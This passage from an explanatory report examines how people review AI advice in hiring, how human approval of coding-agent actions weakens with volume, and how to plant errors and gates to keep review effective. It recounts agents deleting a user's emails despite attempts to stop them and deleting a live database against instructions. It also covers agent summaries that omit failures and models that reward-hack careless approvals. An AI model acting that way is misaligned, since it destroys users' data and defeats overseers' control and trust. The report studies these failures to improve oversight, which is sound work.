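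Albright argues that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. People can see a judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can share the blame if the release goes wrong. Hiring has the same imbalance, since the firm notices an unsuitable person at an interview but never learns which rejected applicants were good. Seeing the word "interview" on the screen may therefore make a recruiter more willing to take a chance on an applicant, even when the facts are the same.

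*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that the reform widened the racial gap in releases. According to American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled the lenient default about two-thirds of the time. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4.

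Research on sentencing has found similar patterns. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, reports that a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. Judges may depart from a score because they know something relevant that it leaves out, so a difference between groups is not proof of prejudice. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the economists Stevenson and Doleac, who conclude that reducing bias in an algorithm's scores will not necessarily reduce bias in how people use them.

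### People who followed biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which participants mostly followed advice, unlike the judges in Kentucky, who often resisted it. The 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. In each task they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then chose three people to interview.

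Two of the candidates were white and two belonged to one other group: Black, Asian or Hispanic. The candidates' names and their memberships of student and cultural societies signalled their group. A separate panel had rated the work histories of these four as about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that person. In the remaining tasks, participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so every task showed a preference.

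Participants did their first task without advice, then three with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI advice and based the moderate bias on how three language models ranked similar résumés. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants chose more white candidates than other candidates.

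| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. The often-quoted 90% figure applies only to completely one-sided advice for well-paid jobs. Decisions made with neutral advice did not differ significantly from those made with no advice, which is encouraging for a firm that wants to correct its model.

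The study's design probably made the AI's advice unusually influential. The four candidates were equally good, so participants had little else on which to base a choice. They also had little time, and they were paid the same $8.65 whatever they chose. A recruiter will usually see larger differences between applicants, so the results are most informative about borderline cases. But those are also the cases in which a small bias in the model is most likely to change the outcome.

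Distrust of the recommendations protected people mainly when the advice matched common stereotypes. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when one-sided advice favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs and others for badly paid ones, but by 49% when it went against these stereotypes. Perhaps people recognise a familiar prejudice and discount it, but do not notice an unfamiliar one. Gao and colleagues found that recent models that still show a racial gap tend to favour Black candidates, so a recruiter who is alert to traditional discrimination might miss this bias. However, the gaps in those models were far smaller than those in the experiment's one-sided advice.

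Wilson and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Some took it before screening candidates and others afterwards. Taking it first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%. The overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

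It is unclear whether the test made people more resistant to biased advice. It seems to have shifted their choices in general, including choices made without advice. If a model already favours Black candidates for well-paid jobs, a further shift towards them would add to that bias. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, so a firm could not use the scores to identify its least biased recruiters.

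### Professionals who knew which AI was fair

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested professionals and gave them a financial incentive to choose well. The three-stage study came mainly from the European Commission's research centre.

1. People from Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and decided how much money to return to somebody who had lent them some.
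2. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, to predict who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.
3. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, the fair AI or the generic AI.

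The professionals saw each applicant's characteristics in a table, with the AI's grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. They earned more if the person they hired solved more sums correctly, or if the person they lent to returned more money. The researchers told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair AI would not.

The warning did not change how often the professionals followed the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time with either AI. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Because they followed it so rarely, they earned no more than the professionals who had no AI.

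The advice still changed which groups did well.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI strongly favored men, and even a weak influence adds up if it pushes nearly every choice between a man and a woman toward the man. A low rate of agreement with the model therefore doesn't show that people have filtered out its bias.

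The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap, possibly because the professionals cared more about nationality. They had rated gender the least important of the six characteristics. Before making any choices, they had also said which types of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their decisions about equally in all three groups. They seem to have kept their own preferences and added the AI's advice to them. This resembles the invented example, in which a model with no gap could not prevent one.

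The task was somewhat artificial, because a good employee meant someone who could add quickly, and the professionals could not read a CV or ask questions. In follow-up interviews, participants doubted that the AI could rate an interview and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override it. Some also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A firm that wants its recruiters to correct unfair advice therefore has to tell them that doing so is part of their job.

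### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown recruiters 100 recommended candidates for each job. It uses a cross-encoder, a model that takes a job advert and a CV together as input and scores how well they match. Recruiters can examine the list or skip it and search for themselves. The search results hide names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

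The data cover 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each method, the researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. To judge the AI by itself, they took as many of its highest-ranked candidates for each job as the recruiter had contacted.

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, after skipping the list | 0.813 |
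| Recruiter who examined the list | 0.854 |
| – candidates chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters produced more balanced lists than the AI when they chose from its recommendations, and the most balanced lists when they then searched as well. The ratio also rose at each stage of selection. For recruiters working alone, it was 0.687 among the candidates they saw in the search results, 0.693 among those they clicked on and 0.813 among those they contacted. Greater balance did not seem to make the matches worse, because candidates were no less likely to respond positively.

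Other features of the study weaken the case that the combination caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The AI's top picks were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked at the list (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), which implies a score of roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. The two sets of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, and the combination's advantage over recruiters alone was only 0.04. The paper's text gives this advantage as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.

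The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated every electrician alike. Within the same line of work, the ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, and women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 categories. The overall figures therefore reflect both the kinds of jobs on offer and how recruiters treated men and women. They are useful for comparing methods, but cannot be used to work out how much of a gap is due to discrimination.

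### Why the results differ

Online participants largely copied a biased AI, European professionals often ignored one, and Danish recruiters produced more balanced lists after seeing one. The three studies differed in several ways at once.

| | Online participants | European professionals | Jobindex recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Simulated advice | Random forest | Cross-encoder |
| Task | Choose three of five | Choose one of two | Search for suitable people |
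| Reward | Fixed fee | Depended on the choice | Ordinary work |
| Could see the group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could skip the advice | No | No | Yes |

The task probably explains part of the difference in how much people relied on the advice. The online participants had to choose among equally good candidates in four minutes, while the professionals compared six simple facts and could easily form their own opinion. The professionals were paid for results and would have earned more by following the AI, but they may not have believed it was better than they were.

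Knowing about a bias does not have a consistent effect. Wilson and colleagues told participants only that they were interested in whether AI made similar decisions to people and saved time. They cite another experiment in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. But the professionals learned about the generic AI's bias in advance and still followed it as often as the fair one. Noticing a suspicious pattern oneself may affect people more than reading a warning, though no study here compared the two.

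Hiding identities removes the most direct way to override selectively, because a recruiter who doesn't know an applicant's group cannot deliberately favour it, although a CV may still contain clues. This may be one reason the Danish recruiters reduced the AI's bias. They could also look beyond the recommended candidates, whereas everyone else had to choose from the people on the screen. The firm's recruiter has a fixed pile of applications, so only hiding identities would be easy to copy there.

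Balanced recommendations do not always lead to balanced choices. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study in which people chose from lists that an AI had balanced by gender. The balancing reduced gender bias for some professions, but the bias persisted for others where people had strong preferences. A firm should therefore measure bias in the final choices separately for each type of job.

### The missing experiment

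None of these studies tested a language model with a debiasing prompt, and no published experiment appears to have compared people's decisions with and without such a prompt. The closest studies, such as those by Gerszberg and colleagues and by Nguyen and Tan, recorded only the models' answers.

Correcting the model should remove most of the bias in the joint decision if recruiters behave like the online participants, but only some of the gaps if they behave like the European professionals. Neither prediction is safe for a debiasing prompt, because a prompt does more than the corrections in those two studies, where the researchers balanced the recommendations directly or removed information from the AI. It may change how many people the model recommends and what reasons it writes, and a recruiter who reads a paragraph about an applicant's strengths may respond differently from one who sees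 only a grade.

### A trial with four arms

A trial with four arms could settle the question for the firm: the recruiter alone, the model alone, the recruiter with the uncorrected model, and the recruiter with the corrected model. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a method for comparing a person alone, an algorithm alone and the two together, and applies it to bail decisions that a judge made with and without risk recommendations. The firm would add a second version of the model to that comparison.

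1. Choose past applications on which experienced recruiters have agreed the right answer. Include many borderline cases, but also some clear ones, so that following the model has a cost when it is wrong.
2. Turn each application into a matched pair. Each recruiter sees one version, and another recruiter in the same arm sees the other.
3. Run the model by itself on every version, with and without the debiasing prompt. This arm needs no recruiters.
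4. Randomly assign recruiters to work alone, with the uncorrected model or with the corrected one. Switching a recruiter between the two models could affect the results, because distrust of one might carry over to the other.
5. Keep the time limit, the screen and any masking of names the same as in daily work. Do not tell recruiters which version of the model they have, and explain the purpose only at the end.
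6. Compare the groups' interview rates in each arm, along with accuracy and the three shares *m*, *k* and *r*.

The effect of the prompt on the joint decision is the gap with the corrected model minus the gap with the uncorrected one. The other two arms help explain this effect. The table shows two illustrative sets of results, where a positive gap means group A gets more interviews.

| Arm | Firm 1: gap in points | Firm 2: gap in points |
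|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | +9 | 0 |
| Model alone, uncorrected | −10 | −10 |
| Model alone, corrected | 0 | 0 |
| Recruiter with uncorrected model | +2 | −8 |
| Recruiter with corrected model | +10 | 0 |

The prompt works equally well on the model in both firms. At Firm 2 it also makes the interviews fair, because the recruiters had no bias of their own and had been copying the model's. At Firm 1 it exposes a bias among the recruiters, which a test of the model alone would have missed. That firm could hide the applicants' names from its recruiters, or require a written reason for each override, and then repeat the trial.

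The trial needs many decisions because it compares one gap with another. If recruiters interview about half of the applicants and each decision is independent, the firm needs about 7.85/*d*² decisions for each group in each recruiter arm to have, again, an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in the gap.

| Change to detect | Decisions per group in each arm | Recruiters per arm, at 100 decisions each |
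|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,140 | 63 |
| 8 points | 1,230 | 25 |
| 10 points | 785 | 16 |

These figures are rough. The number needed would be somewhat lower if the trial compared two versions of the same application, and higher if recruiters differed greatly in how they treat the groups. Few firms have 75 recruiters to spare for a three-arm trial, so several firms would probably have to run it together, or a software supplier could organise it among its customers.

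The trial uses past applications, so nobody loses a job because a recruiter worked with the uncorrected model. But recruiters may be more careful or less careful when they know their decisions won't take effect. After the trial, the firm should keep calculating *m*, *k* and *r* for its real applicants where it can lawfully collect the data. Real applicants differ in more than their group, so a gap in these figures would be a reason to re-examine the overrides, but it would not by itself prove that the recruiter had treated anyone unfairly.

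## Keeping human review effective over many cases and agent actions

A trial can show how well recruiters correct a model over 100 decisions, but they may correct it less reliably after a year. Review tends to weaken as cases accumulate, and agents create many more cases because one task can require dozens of permissions.

### Why review weakens with volume

Fatigue is one reason human reviewers miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and approved or refused each command it proposed. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two figures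 come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. If the firm's model is right 98% of the time, the recruiter has a 36% chance of reading 50 recommendations in a row without encountering an error. A recruiter who approves everything unread saves time immediately, is still right 98% of the time, and will seldom, if ever, hear about the mistakes.

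The loss of practice that Bainbridge described takes longer. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill. They also cite research in which experts relied too much on AI, especially when working slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an unfamiliar language.

Reviewers can also lose track of what the system is doing, which psychologists call a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing the relevant facts and understanding them together. A recruiter who approves recommendations one at a time may not notice that the model has started rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, because each rejection looks reasonable by itself.

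### What agents add

Suppose the firm's agent takes 40 steps to arrange one interview, such as opening the file, looking up a qualification, checking calendars and writing the invitation. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the agent completes all 40 without a mistake only 67% of the time. But if a recruiter has to approve every step, only about one request in 100 will contain an error, so almost every request deserves approval even though the task as a whole is unreliable.

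An agent's steps also come faster than a person can read them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer has to keep up with the agent's plans, written reasoning, tools and outputs, all of which may change during the task. The agent's closing summary is easier to read but can omit a failure, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the logs of what the agent did.

The person who oversees an agent is often also its user. A recruiter who needs to fill a post by Friday wants the agent to finish, and refusing any of its actions causes delay. Langer and colleagues write that an effective overseer needs power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A hurried user may have the first two and still oversee poorly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an action should not benefit from the approval. At the recruiter's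 firm, a colleague without the Friday deadline could approve the candidate rejections.

### Choosing the approval gates

The designer first has to decide which actions need permission. Two sensible tests are whether the firm can undo an action and whether it affects anyone outside the firm. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, requiring permission only for irreversible actions would stop the firm's agent about once every 125 actions. The firm's rate would probably be higher, because letters to applicants are a large part of the work.

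| Action by the firm's agent | Possible gate |
|---|---|
| Read an application or a calendar | None |
| Write a note in the firm's own files | None, since the recruiter can undo it |
| Look up a qualification on an outside website | Automatic check |
| Send invitations | Recruiter approves ten at a time |
| Send a rejection | Recruiter approves each one |
| Delete an application | The agent has no permission to do this |

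An agent can also ask for approval of actions singly or in batches. A single request arrives just before the action, but it interrupts the user and often lacks context. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. With ten invitations side by side, the recruiter might notice that all ten are for graduates of two universities. But one click then approves everything, so a batch has to be small enough to read.

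Claude Code's users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. The comparison is only suggestive, because plans may need changes more often than commands do, and users may reject a plan simply to ask for a revision.

The designer can also have software check the actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent may freely read files and edit those in its own project. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If that model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns the decision to the user.

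How such a check is set up determines how much work is left for people. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions (8.5%). A slower second stage re-examined only the blocked actions and reduced the false alarms to 40 (0.4%). But the two stages together let through 17% of the 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

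Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, apply the same idea to text. Their system writes medication instructions for patients and checks how readable they are and whether they contradict the recorded dose. A person must review any text that fails a check before the patient sees it, and a supervisor tracks how often this happens and adjusts the thresholds. They built the system but did not test it with users. The firm could similarly hold back any rejection for a missing licence if the word "licence" appears in the application.

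One programmer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* combines these approaches. He relies on the automatic check for his own code, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review himself.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people oversee a coding agent. In the table, a turn is the agent's work from the user's message until the agent stops.

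| Claude Code in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Sessions in which new users approve everything automatically | About 20% |
| The same, for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns that users with about ten sessions interrupt | 5% |
| Turns that more experienced users interrupt | About 9% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks off | 25% |

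Experienced users therefore approve fewer individual actions but step in more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not necessarily approving every action. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions are about getting the job done, so counting them is a poor way to tell whether users notice danger.

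*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they objected to its output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. People who approve commands almost automatically can still be demanding about results.

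Most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The test with planted commands is more informative because every planted command deserved a refusal. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. Blocking every command that either the testers or the check flagged would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so asking a person about every action added almost nothing to the check.

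The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the automatic check the default. Anthropic also reports figures from real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen between the two, so the difference may partly reflect the users and their tasks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

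### An instruction to wait that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost more than 200 emails to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing without her permission (TechBriefly, 2026). It had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but she lost the emails after connecting it to her larger main inbox.

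A model's context window limits how much text it can consider at once. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the task filled the window, and Yue's instruction was lost when the software compressed earlier text to make room. The agent began deleting emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it continued despite her attempts to stop it remotely, and that she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

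Yue had written an instruction, but there was no approval gate. An instruction in the conversation works only as long as the model still has it and follows it. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters thought Yue's instruction was almost certain to disappear sooner or later because it was part of the chat. With a gate, the email software would have blocked every deletion until Yue clicked a button, whether or not the agent still had the instruction. The small inbox was also a poor test because it never filled the context window. Yue understood what was happening and wanted to stop it, but she couldn't do so from her phone.

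In an earlier failure of this kind, in 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025).

### The argument that overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce one another. Effective oversight requires attention, critical judgement, situation awareness and knowledge of the work. People maintain these by doing the work, but an agent takes over most of it. People are left with a stream of requests that nearly always deserve approval, which trains them to approve. Bainbridge's irony implies that the problem grows as agents improve.

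The evidence for each step varies.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Experiments in many fields | Measured |
| People catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session | Anthropic's test, which compared different people | Measured once |
| Writing essays with a language model reduces connectivity in the brain | Early recordings of brain activity | Measured, but on another task |
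| Months of overseeing agents weaken a person's judgement | Older research on automation, users' own accounts | Inferred |
| Careless approvals make later models harder to oversee | A proposed mechanism and research on sycophancy | Inferred |

The last claim is about the feedback loop that arises if a developer uses approvals as training data. In the firm's illustrative figures, the recruiter corrects 40 of the model's 100 errors and replaces 45 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones. If the developer treats approvals as good answers and overrides as bad ones, 60 of the 915 "good" answers are wrong. Of the 85 "bad" answers, 45 were right, so more than half of the overrides would train the model to avoid a correct answer.

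Now suppose the recruiter tires, corrects only ten errors and changes nine right answers to wrong ones. The approvals then include 90 errors among 981 answers, or 9.2%, hardly better than the 10% in the model's unreviewed output. Approval barely raises the chance that an answer is right, so training on the approvals could mostly reward answers that a tired person finds easy to accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

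Nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating, but the firm can easily avoid contributing to it by keeping routine approvals out of the training data and using only cases where experienced recruiters have agreed on the answer.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate a document, whereas people using an agent have to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. They add that some users already report trouble staying attentive, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

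Judging a document does differ from authorising an action, but users' own reports are weak evidence of lasting harm. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newer users, which gives the objection some support. That support would be stronger if they also caught more planted errors, but Anthropic has not reported whether they do.

Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since gates and batch review are themselves tools. But they note that explanations help only people who have the attention to read them, and can be wrong or anchor the reader. A better screen also cannot shorten a shift or teach a reviewer the subject. Anthropic's test is evidence against their view, because the automatic check did far better than people on dangerous commands. That does not mean a tool can judge everything, since a command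 that deletes a database is easier to recognise than an unfair reason for rejecting a bookkeeper.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have made agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that users want conflicting things, so an agent flexible enough to serve them all will sometimes fail. And if developers train agents on people's preferences, poor oversight would corrupt the training meant to make oversight unnecessary. This last point is strongest where human approval is the main training signal, and weaker where a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof.

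### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose 802 developers produced far more and reviewed less. If weaker review quickly did serious damage, it should show there. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect).

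| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Mitchell and colleagues would predict this pattern.

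Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the earlier review had prevented few serious mistakes, or the automated reviewers caught those mistakes instead. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test whether reviewers were losing skill.

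Other studies also suggest that reviewers are not always inattentive. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At one company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. People may review a smaller share of AI-written code but examine that share quite closely.

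*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI in public projects closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes, but the gap disappeared when changes were weighted by contributor. Whether a change gets reviewed may therefore depend more on who submits it than on whether AI helped write it.

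### What reversions can miss

People revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written, which would make AI's record look better.

The number of faulty changes can also grow while the share of changes reversed stays constant. If a company reverses 2% of 1,000 changes and later 2% of 2,000, the number of faulty changes has risen from 20 to 40. At the company in the study, the estimated number of reversions per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Users may therefore have met more faults even though the share of changes reversed fell.

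Security flaws are particularly easy to miss because a program can work perfectly until somebody exploits one. Baumann and colleagues used an automatic scanner to count the flaws that each change introduced. Code from sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines had about 3.8 times as many flaws per line as code that people wrote. The programmers were early adopters working on public projects, so the ratio may differ at a company. Still, quality could fall in this way without anyone reverting the changes.

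The firm gets even less warning, since it rarely learns that it has rejected a suitable applicant. A steady number of complaints therefore doesn't show that the recruiter is still catching the model's mistakes.

### Monitoring the review

The firm can check whether human review is getting worse while the system is running. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings show. It lists approval times, edits, rejections and the quality of sampled reviews as evidence that approval is genuine. The following procedure is based on this evidence and the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose.

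1. Record how long each review takes. It is a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if a long application takes no longer than a short one.
2. Record overrides by week and by hour of the shift. A falling rate can mean that the model has improved or that the recruiter has stopped objecting, so it calls for a closer look.
3. Record whether the recruiter opens the original application, especially before a rejection.
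4. Plant known errors among the recommendations, and have the software stop any letter that would result from one.
5. If the recruiter begins to miss more of them, offer a break, a different task or more training.
6. Rotate recruiters between reviewing and other work, and have them assess some applications each month without the model. Compare these decisions with answers that experienced colleagues have agreed.
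7. Have a second person re-examine a sample of past decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several such measures but report no trial of the combination. Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because the firm knows the right answer to each one. Review times and overrides are easier to collect and can help the firm decide when to look more closely.

### What 60 planted errors can show

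Suppose the firm plants 60 errors over two months and the recruiter catches 24, or 40% (again, the figures are illustrative). A different set of 60 would probably have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how different. With *p* the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

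For 24 out of 60, this gives a range of about 29% to 53%. The range includes the 45% the recruiter needs to offset changing 5% of the model's right answers to wrong ones, so the firm cannot yet tell whether the review makes its decisions more or less accurate.

Planting more errors would help, but it would take time. If the recruiter's true catch rate is 40%, the firm needs about 750 planted errors for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 45%, which would take about two years at 30 a month. A larger failure would show up much sooner. If the recruiter had caught only 15 of the 60 planted errors, the interval would run from 16% to 37%, and the firm would have good evidence that the review was lowering accuracy.

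The firm also has to measure how often the recruiter overrides correct recommendations, because the break-even point depends on that rate. Suppose the firm's test includes 200 recommendations that experienced colleagues have agreed are correct, and the recruiter overrides ten of them. The estimated rate is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 25% to 81%. While that range stays so wide, planting more errors won't settle whether the recruiter's review does more good than harm.

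The planted errors should resemble the model's own, such as mistakes it made on old applications. They should include both unsuitable people marked "interview" and suitable people marked "reject". If the firm adds 60 errors to 1,000 recommendations that already contain 100, about 15% of the recommendations the recruiter sees are wrong instead of 10%. More frequent errors may keep the recruiter more alert than usual, so the test could slightly overstate the share of errors the recruiter normally catches.

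The timing of the misses can also help detect fatigue. If the recruiter caught 16 of 30 planted errors in the mornings and 8 of 30 in the afternoons, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of fatigue, but a shorter afternoon shift is easy to try before testing again.

With an agent, the firm can plant wrong requests instead of wrong recommendations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* requires the software to block the test action before it has any consequence. The firm should also mark every planted case in its records, or someone may later use a deliberate mistake as training data.

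### Surveillance of the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. A log that shows when a recruiter is tired also shows how fast they work, and a manager could use it to decide on pay or dismissal. They leave the trade-off unresolved and say that more work is needed on how best to apply the measures.

They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being informative once people have a target for it. A recruiter who has to spend two minutes on each application can leave the file open and look elsewhere, and one who has to override 10% of the recommendations can choose them at random. Planted errors are harder to game, but a recruiter could still catch more of them by rejecting the model's advice more often, which is another reason to count the correct recommendations that recruiters reject.

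The firm should tell recruiters that it plants errors, but not which ones, and agree with them in advance on who will see the results and how long the firm will keep them. A large employer can choose to report only group results. A firm with one recruiter cannot make the results anonymous, but it can keep them out of appraisals. Recruiters have less reason to hide fatigue if they expect a missed error to lead to a break rather than count against them.

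## Settling who is responsible for a shared decision

Suppose the firm rejects the bookkeeper and she asks who made the decision. The recruiter could point to the model's recommendation, the firm could point to the recruiter, and the software supplier could reply that its product only gives advice. If she has to accept all of these answers, nobody is responsible. To address this problem, European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight.

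### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example. A firm with a recruiter in the loop might therefore assume the rule does not apply to it.

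*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice judgment usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, makes that assumption risky. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept secret how it weighted the details and said its customers made the actual decisions.

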